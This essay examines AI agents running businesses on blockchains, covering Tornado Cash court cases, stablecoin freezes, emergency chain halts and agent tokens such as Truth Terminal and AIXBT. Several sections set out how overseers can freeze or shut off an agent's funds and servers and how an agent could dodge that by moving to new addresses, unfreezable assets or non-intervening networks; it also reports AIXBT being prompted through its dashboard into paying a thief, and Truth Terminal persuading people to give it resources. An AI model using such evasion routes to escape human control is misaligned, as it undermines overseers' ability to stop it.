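Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If half of all blocks exclude a customer's transaction, the customer waits an average of two blocks, or 24 seconds. The average wait rises to two minutes if 90% of blocks exclude it, and to twenty minutes at 99%. A small minority of validators can therefore keep a pool in use, because only one has to include the transaction and a delay of a few minutes does little harm to someone who is hiding money.

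Validators who leave Tornado Cash withdrawals out of their own blocks don't stop other validators from including them. They could do much more damage by refusing to build on any block that contained one. If a large enough majority did this, those blocks would drop out of the chain, and the validators who produced them would lose their rewards. Miners considered a soft fork of this kind in 2016, after the theft from The DAO.

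Willett writes in his introduction to Ethereum that smart-contract accounts "do not require validators". This is misleading, since validators still have to include a call to a pool in a block. His claim that nobody can remove or alter the pools is accurate in that no single person can. Ethereum's users could still agree to adopt a hard fork that changed the pools, as they did to recover The DAO's money.

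### Whether anyone can own the pools

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blacklisted the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later it replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its DAO. OFAC acted because the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization already under sanctions, had laundered stolen money through Tornado Cash. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software. Customers could apply for a license to recover money from the pools, and people could still work with the published code as long as they did not use it to pool or transfer funds.

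Six users, including Almeida and Vitale, sued the Treasury. A district court in Texas ruled against them, but the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in an opinion by Judge Willett.

The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. Willett based his decision only on the question of whether the pools were property.

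He reasoned that property, in ordinary usage, is something people can own, and that ownership usually includes the right to keep others from using it. The Treasury's own brief had defined property as something "that can be made the subject of ownership". Nobody can stop others from using an immutable contract, and even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

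The Treasury relied on its regulations, which list "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever" as kinds of property. It argued that the developers had made the public a standing offer by publishing and advertising the code, and that customers accepted it by using a pool. The district court had agreed and compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. He added that a contract needs at least two parties, while a deposit involved only the depositor, and that if the developers had ever made an offer, they permanently withdrew it in 2020.

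Willett rejected the argument about services because a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were a tool that customers used. Finally, the Treasury compared the pools to patents and copyrights, which are intangible property, and argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools in a similar way. Willett answered that patents, unlike the pools, have owners, and that the fees for TORN holders came from the relayer registry, not the pools. The Treasury had not shown that any foreign national collected those fees.

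The Treasury has a better case if Tornado Cash is treated as one service. The website attracted customers, the relayers made withdrawals more private, and the voters received fees, but all of this would have been worthless without the pools. The district court took this view when it found that the DAO had an interest in contracts from which it earned money. Under Willett's reading, developers can prevent OFAC from sanctioning the most valuable part of a service by making it immutable, while still earning money from the parts they control. He acknowledged the danger of technology that nobody can control, but thought that Congress would have to change the law.

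But his reading has a practical advantage. On Ethereum, people can send money to an address without its owner's consent, so while the pools were on the blacklist, a stranger could expose someone to liability by sending them ether through Tornado Cash.

The ruling also does not give software general immunity. Willett thought people could own contracts that someone still controlled, and he noted that developers could disconnect those contracts to comply with sanctions. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" under the law, and his conclusion that the contracts were not property did not settle who owned the ether inside them.

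In March 2025 OFAC lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. This went further than the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about immutable contracts required. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* notes that the court's ruling did little to restrict criminal prosecutions.

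### Pertsev's conviction

Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev in August 2022, days after the sanctions. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court found that he had developed and maintained a tool that criminals used to launder over $2 billion, according to *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), a statement from the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak). Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024) quotes one of the judges calling Tornado Cash "a tool intended for criminals".

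Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash developer sentenced to more than five years imprisonment* reports the prosecutors' argument that the developers could have done more to keep known criminal wallets from using the website. The prosecutors did not need to show that Pertsev could shut the pools. The defense can answer that a criminal blocked by the website could have gone to the pools directly, but continuing to offer criminals an easier way in is different from failing to stop them.

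The website's role has therefore become an issue in Pertsev's appeal. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) relays an account of a preliminary hearing by Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin developer who attended. Prosecutors had based their claim that most transactions came through the website on 123 records from one relayer over one week. The defense called this sample too small and possibly unrepresentative.

The second complaint is more serious. The 123 transactions were not a random sample. Customers who used that relayer in that week may have differed from everyone else, and people laundering stolen money may have avoided the website more than other customers did. Adding more records from the same relayer wouldn't fix this. A random sample of the same size would have estimated the website's share to within about nine percentage points, which might have been enough to show a majority.

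De Boer also objects that the conviction sets no end to Pertsev's responsibility for what strangers do with contracts he cannot change. She compares the case to blaming a carmaker when robbers escape in one of its cars. Her objection is persuasive for transactions made after Pertsev stopped working on the project, but less so for the period before his arrest, when he still maintained parts of the service that he could change. The comparison also leaves out what he knew. A carmaker that kept servicing a getaway car after seeing reports of the robbery would be more to blame than one that had only sold it.

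Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. When the DeFi Education Fund wrote about the case in 2026, the court had not set a date for the full hearing, and the moderator of the conference panel hoped it would take place in 2027.

### Storm's trial and the question of maintenance

US prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions, and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It deadlocked on the other two charges after five days, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

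The IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* says that Storm and his co-founders took more than $12 million in profits, and that Storm knowingly transmitted hundreds of millions of dollars from the hack of Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, even after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group. The profits are consistent with Willett's finding that the pools paid their creators nothing, since the founders could earn money from parts of the business outside the pools. But because the founders did profit, "no owner" is a poor description of the whole business.

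Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. At a hearing on 9 April 2026 she asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said it was not. She then asked about maintaining it, and he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," Failla told him, according to Crypto Valley Journal, though she warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

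Storm's lawyers relied on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a case about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyrights. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that knowing about the infringement did not make the provider liable. It would be liable only if it intended the infringement, for example by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. The prosecutors answered that Storm's case was different because he had deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash while collecting millions in fees.

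Both arguments depend on how much of Tornado Cash was still run by Storm. If he had published the pools and had no further involvement, the prosecution would have to base its case on publishing alone. The US Justice Department has moved away from such cases. After the verdict, one of its officials, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime and that the department would not approve new charges over truly decentralized software that merely automates payments between users. Federal prosecutors in New York nonetheless sought a second trial on the two undecided charges, each carrying up to twenty years in prison.

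They asked for a date in October 2026. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that Failla instead chose 26 April 2027, with a final conference six days earlier. When she set the date, she had not yet ruled on Storm's request, so the existing conviction was also in doubt. Semenov, the third founder, also faces US charges.

### Whether the surviving pools are a firm

The Tornado Cash pools, like other immutable contracts that keep no revenue for anyone, barely qualify as ownerless firms. They make no plans and hire nobody, and they can't cut prices or advertise when demand falls.

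Tornado Cash's pools lack the internal capital that Buterin's 2014 classification requires of a DAO. Every deposit in a pool corresponds to a password that someone can use to withdraw the same amount, so even a pool full of ether has no money of its own to pay a programmer or a lawyer.

One could instead count the whole of Tornado Cash as the firm. It would then look much more like a business, with programmers, a brand, a body that voted on new projects, and income for some token holders. But people ran all of these parts, and a prosecutor could charge those people or an attacker could outvote them. Storm and Pertsev could be arrested because they were doing work that the pools could not do automatically.

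An immutable contract can survive the collapse of the business that built it, but it cannot continue that business. If the last customer left, the contracts would remain on Ethereum with any ether people had not withdrawn, and nobody could shut them down.

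## Who can freeze stablecoins, halt chains and switch off servers

Nobody could shut down the Tornado Cash pools, but those pools had no expenses. An AI agent that runs a business has to spend money, so it needs assets that suppliers accept, a blockchain that processes its payments and a computer that runs its program. Outsiders can interfere with each of these without changing the agent's code.

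### The blacklist in a stablecoin

The two main dollar stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains that each coin's smart contract contains a blacklist that the issuer controls. To freeze an address, the issuer sends the contract a transaction that adds the address to the list. The holder can still sign payments with the private key, but the contract rejects them.

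A blacklisted USDC address can't send or receive USDC. A frozen USDT address can't send tokens but can still receive them. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports that the analysis firm BitOK found 463 blacklisted wallets that had received $65.7 million in USDT after their freezes. Tether later destroyed those tokens.

After destroying a balance, Tether can also issue the same amount to someone else. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether doing this for customers who had mistakenly sent tokens to unusable addresses. The same steps work when the holder objects, so Tether can take USDT from anyone with a few transactions of its own, whereas Ethereum's users needed a hard fork to take ether back from The DAO's attacker.

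The US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze or seize their tokens, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. These issuers therefore can't offer an ownerless firm a dollar token that nobody could freeze.

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and reissued about 1.2 billion to victims and law enforcement, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, counts 4,858 addresses and more than $2.24 billion frozen over 12 months. *StableAML* (2026), a study of money laundering, cites a 2025 estimate that more than $1 billion in USDC had been frozen.

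Few holders get a freeze lifted. According to EMM Legal, Tether has removed 3.6% of the addresses it has blacklisted from its blacklist. BitOK found that Tether had released 19% of the USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year from May 2024, but only 1.2% of what it froze in the following year. The drop may be partly because the later holders had had less time to appeal. A holder who wants the money back has to prove ownership, often through police and courts in several countries. COINTURK cites a Bloomberg report that Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20% in some cases. An ownerless firm would struggle to recover frozen funds because it has no owner to make the claim.

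### What a freeze would leave an agent

Suppose an agent holds $1,000 each of USDC, ether and a token tied to its own name, all at one Ethereum address.

| Intervention | USDC it can spend | Ether it can spend | Own token it can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle blacklists the address | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Someone with administrator powers pauses the agent's token | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Nearly all validators refuse its transactions | $0 | $0 | $0 |
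| Validators halt the whole chain | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A company that relays its transactions refuses them | $1,000, by another route | $1,000, by another route | $1,000, by another route |
| Its hosting company stops the server | $0, until a copy with the key runs elsewhere | $0, until a copy with the key runs elsewhere | $0, until a copy with the key runs elsewhere |

The first row overstates what the agent has left after the freeze. If it spends $10 a day, the full $3,000 lasts 300 days, and the freeze appears to cut this to 200. But the token is worth $1,000 only while people expect the agent to stay in business. If they sell when they hear about the freeze, the agent has little more than its ether left, which lasts 100 days. An agent without ether would be worse off, since Ethereum charges its fees in ether and someone else would have to pay them.

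A blacklist applies only to an address, so the agent could collect future income at a new one. The USDC at the old address would stay frozen, and Circle could blacklist the new address too if it noticed the connection.

The agent could also hold DAI, which software issues against collateral. This would reduce its dependence on Circle but not end it, because MakerDAO has used USDC to keep DAI at a dollar. When USDC lost its peg in March 2023, MakerDAO's voters had to pass emergency changes to the module that exchanges USDC and DAI.

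### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 someone stole about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI has blamed North Korea. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a timeline based on work by the analysis firm TRM Labs. The attacker emptied Binance wallets on ten blockchains, mostly in about 20 minutes from 20:05 UTC. Tether froze 971.1 million USDT at 21:01, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. By 00:30, companies and one committee had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the total.

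Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident. TRM's timeline puts Tether's main freeze 37 minutes after the largest transfers and 56 minutes after the theft began. Either way, most of the money had already left Binance when the first large freeze took effect. The freezes worked because the attacker had left large sums in stablecoins at known addresses.

The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. Ripple froze $40.5 million of its dollar stablecoin but could not freeze $296 million in XRP, the currency of the blockchain the company is associated with. In an earlier theft, of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of the stolen assets were ether, and investigators initially reported only about $43 million frozen. Days after that theft, the FBI reported in a public notice, *North Korea Responsible for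 $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), that the thieves had already converted some of the assets and spread them over thousands of addresses.

The two cases differ mostly in what the thieves took, as Novaknown argues. A quick response doesn't help much when the stolen asset has no issuer.

The attacker also paid to get out of assets that could be frozen. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that the attacker had swapped $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether, a loss of about 12%. That loss is a rough measure of the premium a holder will pay for unfreezable money when expecting a freeze within the hour. An honest agent has less reason to pay it, and holding ether would expose the agent to price swings while its bills stayed in dollars.

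Freezes can also come too late. Wu and colleagues examined freezes of more than $1.5 billion in USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. At least 7.3% of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses already held none of the stablecoin when the freeze took effect. Some of those holders may have moved their money for unrelated reasons, and the percentages count addresses, not dollars. But a freeze is an ordinary transaction that must wait to be included in a block, and a holder who expects one can pay for a transfer to go first. Whoever orders the transactions in that block then determines whether the money leaves before the freeze.

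### Stopping a blockchain or overruling it

An issuer can freeze only its own token, but the people who run a blockchain may be able to stop everything on it, including the blockchain's own currency. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 130 cases in which people used emergency powers and checked the timing and results of 52 in detail.

In October 2022 an attacker stole about $570 million by exploiting a BNB Chain bridge, a contract that moves assets to and from other blockchains. The chain's validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which limited the losses but also stopped everyone else's payments on the network. The chain's operators also wrote a blacklist of addresses into its software. Elem and Talmon class the halt as a decision by a small, fixed group of key holders, and report that such groups typically took about 30 minutes to contain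 an attack.

Validators on Sui, another blockchain, acted more selectively in May 2025, after a theft of $220 million from Cetus, a token exchange. They refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which froze $162 million. Everyone else could still use the network. Cetus then asked for a vote on changing the software to recover the money. Validators and other holders with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the Sui Foundation abstained. The recovered funds went to a multisig that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec held the keys.

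The number of validators needed to freeze an address depends on the blockchain's design. On Ethereum, a small minority of validators can usually defeat a freeze by ignoring it. Many newer blockchains approve a transaction only when validators with more than two-thirds of the stake have signed it, so validators with one-third of the stake can block an address by withholding their signatures. An agent is therefore easier to freeze on these chains, even though thousands of people may own the currency.

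The best-documented case from 2026 followed the Binance theft. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum and has a Security Council with emergency powers. At 00:08 UTC, about four hours after the theft began, the council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of the attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. The council didn't need the cooperation of Ethereum's validators, because Arbitrum keeps its own record of who holds the ether deposited there. How hard it is to seize a firm's ether therefore depends on the network where the firm keeps it.

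Decisions take longer when a whole community has to agree. After a theft from the token exchange Balancer in November 2025, Gnosis Chain froze the stolen funds and then recovered $9.4 million through a hard fork in December. The fork took about 30 days, almost as long as the one that returned The DAO's ether.

The exchange Bybit scanned 166 blockchains and found active freezing functions in 16, plus another 19 that could add them with minor changes. VeChain, one of the blockchains it named, doesn't deny that it can carry out a freeze but disputes who can order one. It says its validators block addresses under a 2019 community vote and that no administrator can do so alone.

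Some operators refuse to intervene. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* reports that THORChain, a network for exchanging one blockchain's currency for another's, handled most of the proceeds of the Bybit theft because none of its operators would freeze or reject the transfers. An agent could look for networks like this to avoid freezes, but their operators also wouldn't block transfers by someone who stole its key.

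### Whether an off-switch is worth having

The Balancer theft affected two generations of the exchange's contracts. Both had a switch for pausing trading that worked only for a fixed period after launch, so that the contracts would eventually become immutable. That period had expired for the older pools, so nobody could stop the attack there, but the team used the switch in the newer pools to contain the loss. If an ownerless firm were built on immutable contracts, nobody could stop a similar attack on it either.

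The switch has a cost as well, because whoever controls it can misuse it or lose the key to a thief. Elem and Talmon put the trade-off into a formula. With a single type of attack, it reduces to

$$\text{expected cost} = C + p\,(T D + B),$$

where $C$ is the cost of having to trust whoever holds the switch, $p$ is the probability of an attack, $T$ is the time needed to contain it, $D$ is the damage per minute, and $B$ is the disruption to bystanders.

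Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and would drain $100,000 a minute. The expected loss is $300,000 a year if key holders respond in 30 minutes, and $750,000 if a committee responds in 75 minutes. If both responses cause equal disruption, the key holders are the better choice only if trusting them costs users less than $450,000 a year more than trusting the committee.

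Elem and Talmon acknowledge that nobody can measure that cost with much confidence. The formula also assumes that money drains at a steady rate. At Binance, most of it was gone within 20 minutes, so neither group would have prevented the main loss. They could only have gone after the money once it had moved, and the type of asset mattered more for that than the formula allows.

People can also give up an emergency power after using it. StakeWise, a staking service, recovered $20.7 million from the Balancer attacker when its seven-member multisig destroyed the StakeWise tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an address its DAO controlled. Its team then started a vote to renounce the power, which would protect future tokens from the multisig but leave them more exposed to theft.

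### Servers, relays and exchanges

Most agents run on a rented server, and the company that owns the server can shut it down over an unpaid bill, a court order or a breach of its terms. The server can also stop by accident. The agent's money stays on the blockchain, but nobody can spend it again if the server held the only copy of the private key.

Keeping copies on several servers solves that problem, but any host with the whole key could steal the funds. A better arrangement splits the key among five hosts so that any three can sign together, using the kind of secret sharing Buterin proposed in 2013. Payments can then continue if two hosts fail, and two dishonest hosts can't steal the funds.

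If each server is down 1% of the time, an agent with a single server loses about 88 hours a year. With five servers that fail independently, the chance that at least three are down at once is roughly

$$10 \times 0.01^3 = 0.00001,$$

or about five minutes a year. The advantage disappears if all five hosts rent their machines from the same cloud company, because one failure there could stop them together. The agent would also be back to depending on a single company, even though it had contracts with five.

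Blockchains have the same weakness when many validators use one cloud company. A chain that needs signatures from more than two-thirds of the stake stops if validators holding one-third of it go offline at once. A cloud company that hosts that many validators could halt the chain without holding any tokens, even by accident.

An agent must also reach the blockchain, often through a company that relays its transactions. If the company refuses, the agent can look for another route, as Tornado Cash's customers could after the 2022 sanctions. This is much harder if the agent's program lists only one connection and there is nobody to update it. The company that supplies the agent's AI model could also cut it off.

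Exchanges have more complete control over any money an agent keeps there, because the exchange holds the private keys and the agent has only a claim on the company. Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals after the theft, and customers still couldn't withdraw some currencies the next day. Traders who had borrowed to make their bets couldn't add collateral, so they lost their positions to automatic sales. Binance promised to cover the theft from its own funds, but an agent with a server bill due that night would have had to find the money elsewhere.

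Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, imagine agents that outlive their owners. They argue that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die, and that anyone could revive it by sending it money. This describes a smart contract well, but it fits an agent on rented servers less well, because a payment to the agent's address can't restore a deleted program or a lost key. Hu and Fangting also expect people to control ownerless agents from outside, through websites that delist them, stablecoin issuers that freeze their money and data suppliers that refuse service. The Binance freezes support the point about stablecoins, but the issuers in that case were responding to a huge theft with a known victim. An agent that quietly broke the law might go unnoticed for much longer.

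### Minutes against seconds

A program can send a payment in every Ethereum block, or about once every 12 seconds. The people who might stop it typically take longer to act, according to Elem and Talmon.

| Who acts | Time to contain an attack | Ethereum blocks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of key holders | About 30 minutes | 150 |
| A committee with delegated powers | 60 to 90 minutes | 300 to 450 |
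| A community vote or hard fork | Days to weeks | 7,200 a day |

These times exclude any delay before someone noticed the attack, which was six days for the 2022 theft from Ronin. Key holders were the fastest group, but they scored an average of 38% on Elem and Talmon's measure of containment, compared with 54% for committees. The comparison includes only nine committee cases.

Even a prompt freeze may not stop all the stolen funds. In November 2025 the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze an attacker's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds escaped because the freeze didn't block every method of authorizing a transfer. A flash loan attack is over within one transaction, so people can only try to recover the proceeds.

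The people who control a switch can avoid this delay by using programs too. In January 2026 Linea, a network built on Ethereum, began checking transactions before running them. Applications register conditions that should never occur, and Linea's software simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce one. This can stop an attack before it begins, but only if a developer has anticipated it.

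Issuers could automate freezes as well. Blacklist transactions take very little time. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports that Tether froze all five in a single Ethereum block on 9 November 2026. Much of the delay comes earlier, while people work out which addresses to freeze. A program that skipped this step could act as quickly as a thief, but it would also freeze the tokens of more innocent holders, such as someone who had unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private sale. Because so few freezes are ever lifted, an honest agent frozen by mistake could permanently lose its working capital.

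## Truth Terminal and the AI agents with their own tokens

In October 2024, traders started calling Truth Terminal, a chatbot on the social network X, the first AI millionaire. Its fortune was tokens that strangers had sent it, and it couldn't spend them because its creator held the keys. Some later agents could make payments themselves. One lost about $100,000 to a thief, and another gave away all its tokens by mistake.

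### A grant and a token

Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes in The Information as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, ran a website on which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they made up a religion about goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then trained Llama, Meta's freely available language model, on his own chats with Claude. He wanted a model that talked like him, according to a 2025 interview in Pirate Wires, but a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model was crude and funny, and it constantly brought up goatse. He gave it an account on X in mid-2024.

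Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of its first followers. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the posts in which the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. In July Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted.

Ayrey had created that wallet, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional research grant to the bot and Ayrey. Horowitz and Andreessen's (2024) podcast episode *Truth Terminal* still billed the chatbot as autonomous. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to a person, and his own description of the payment supports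 this.

In October, after the bot had posted about a "Goatseus Maximus", an anonymous person created a token of that name, GOAT, on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token. Its market value (the price of one token times the number in existence) began at $4,000. Buyers coaxed the bot into discussing the token, and it posted an endorsement. Ayrey denied any part in the launch. Many readers of a popular post on X nonetheless concluded that the bot had created the token itself, and the price doubled in a day.

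A user also asked the bot for a wallet address and sent it GOAT. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that the bot held about 1.93 million tokens, which were worth more than $1 million once the price reached $0.52. GOAT's market value later peaked at $1.3 billion, but the bot held only about 0.2% of the roughly one billion tokens, so nearly all the gains from its posts went to other holders.

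### Who ran Truth Terminal

Ayrey said he controlled the bot's wallet, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The bot could not sign transactions, as Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* notes. Many people tried to trick it into sending them money, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

Ayrey also chose which posts the bot replied to and blocked anything racist. He said it wrote all of its own posts and he had deleted only two, both showing the goatse picture. But he had more influence than this suggests. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he selected among "branches", the alternative texts the model could produce. If only one of five branches promotes a token, the person who picks the branch decides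 whether the token gets promoted.

He had a financial interest in that choice because he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 in late October. He said he had never traded any and had deliberately kept his stake low.

The traders also influenced the bot, whose text depended on what it read, by flooding it with messages about tokens. At one point Ayrey complained that "100%" of its branches were promoting coins. He eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto.

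Some people on X thought the bot was an early case of an AI persuading humans to give it resources, which is a step in some scenarios of AI catastrophe. The newsletter amistrongeryet quotes one such post and replies that the story is really about crypto. The donors' motives mostly support the newsletter's view, because people sent the bot new tokens hoping it would advertise them. Ayrey's account is better evidence of AI persuasion, since he told the Collective Intelligence Project that the model's humor had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

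By January 2025 the donated tokens had become a legal problem for him. CryptoRank reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet and intellectual property. Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that his lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving him a huge tax bill on their paper value.

He set up a foundation that could hire staff, buy processors and sign contracts through human custodians. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he discussed the wallet with a financial committee and saw the foundation as a temporary step toward making the bot an autonomous entity.

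The foundation may have left the money without an owner in the ordinary sense, but people still managed it, and they could not simply follow the model's output. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal repeatedly generated offers to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money. If the managers had acted on those offers, the whole treasury would have gone to the man who trained the model.

### How an agent token makes money

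An agent token is a tradable token tied to the name or activity of an AI agent. Its creator can keep some of the tokens at launch and sell them after the price rises. The trading platform charges a fee on each trade, and some platforms share it with the creator or the agent. If the creator receives 1% of the value of each trade, $1 million of trading earns the creator $10,000, whether people are buying or selling.

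The platform has the safer business because it can earn fees without predicting which coins will succeed. Bloomberg reports that users had launched about 14 million coins on Pump.fun, and that the company estimated its fees since January 2024 at about $1 billion, or roughly $71 a coin.

An agent can also receive tokens as gifts. Blockworks compared Truth Terminal's wallet to a billboard, because anyone could send it a new token and traders who looked up the address would see the token's name. By late October 2024 the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless. By January it held more than 500, with a total paper value of $43 million. One gift, a token called BORI, accounted for more than $25 million of that.

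Paper value can be far more than a holder would get by selling. Many tokens trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds both tokens and money. Under a common pricing rule, the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool has $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars, the price is $y/x$, and someone who sells $s$ tokens receives

$$y - \frac{xy}{x+s} = \frac{ys}{x+s}.$$

Let $V = sy/x$ be the paper value of the seller's tokens. The proceeds are then

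$$\frac{yV}{y+V},$$

which is always less than $y$, the money in the pool. For a holding worth $1 million on paper, leaving out fees, the result depends on the size of the pool.

| Money in the pool | Proceeds from selling everything | Fall in the token's price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $909,000 | 17% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 75% |
| $100,000 | $91,000 | 99% |

New buyers might step in after the price falls, but other holders might also sell when they see a famous wallet selling. Lazar thought that GOAT had enough traders for the bot to sell a good part of its stake without moving the price. Most of the bot's other tokens had too few traders for that, and Vasileva says the bot could not readily sell them without killing the projects behind them.

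Ayrey sold 15 million tokens of Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, in a private deal instead of on the open market. They were worth about $22 million at the market price of 23 January 2025. The buyer had to hold them for the long term. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". A private sale doesn't push down the market price, but the seller has to find a buyer willing to risk being unable to resell quickly.

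Holders of GOAT had no claim on any earnings and received no service. Its price depended on how many other people might want it, and therefore on attention. On 20 October 2024 the bot misspelled "groups". Traders suspected that a human was writing its posts, and the price fell nearly 60%, to $0.21. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse as it read more of X, because it imitated what it read. Nothing about the token had changed, and within days Lazar reported a new peak of $0.85.

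In an experiment called Spore.fun, the value of an AI agent's tokens determined whether it could reproduce and whether it survived. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025), an agent could produce two "children" once the total value of its tokens reached $500,000. If the value dropped too low, the agent "died" and its remaining assets went to its parent. Holders of the parent's token voted on what the children would be like.

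Maxwell's 2011 storage program also had children, but they had to satisfy paying customers. A Spore.fun agent needed only a high token price to reproduce, and a speculator can raise the price by buying tokens. Under the pricing rule above, adding $d$ dollars to a pool that holds $y$ dollars multiplies the price by $(1+d/y)^2$. If the agent's tokens are worth $250,000 in total and the pool holds $20,000, a purchase of about $8,300 doubles the price and brings the total to the $500,000 threshold.

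### Luna, ai16z and AIXBT

Luna is a virtual pop star with its own token on Virtuals, a platform for launching AI agents. It posts on X and has paid the winners of a mural contest from its wallet. Payments like these show that software can start a transfer, but people often make the stronger claim that Luna and AIXBT, another agent built on Virtuals, control their own wallets.

AIXBT publishes commentary on crypto markets. Unlike GOAT, its token gives holders access to an analysis service. The token's price could therefore reflect demand for the service as well as attention, though traders who buy it for access also gain or lose money like other holders when the price changes.

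On 18 March 2025 someone stole 55.5 ether from AIXBT. Cryptonews' *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025) put the value at about $106,200. The attacker broke into the agent's dashboard and sent fraudulent prompts that led AIXBT to transfer the ether. The agent's maintainer, 0rxbt, insisted that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". The attacker had used a channel from which the agent already followed instructions, rather than tricking it in a public conversation.

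The theft shows that AIXBT did not have exclusive control of its wallet, since anyone who could use the dashboard could get the agent to pay. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the human team then paused the dashboard and moved the keys. The team evidently had power over the keys too, and could not have secured the remaining money without it.

The theft is weaker evidence about Luna, which may have had different arrangements. Vasileva's claim that all AI agents have wallets under human control fairly described the best-known agents in early 2025, but it was too broad, since some developers were building agents whose operators could not read the wallet keys.

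The investment DAO ai16z, whose name parodied Andreessen's firm, proposed to put an AI in charge of a fund. It later renamed itself ElizaOS after its toolkit for building agents, which Spore.fun also used. Investors would own such a fund even if an AI chose every investment, just as The DAO's investors owned The DAO.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent Lobstar Wilde direct access to its money. On 20 February 2026 he announced that it had a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and that its goal was to turn this into $1 million. HODL FM quotes his post: "Told him make no mistakes." The agent also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a token tied to its name.

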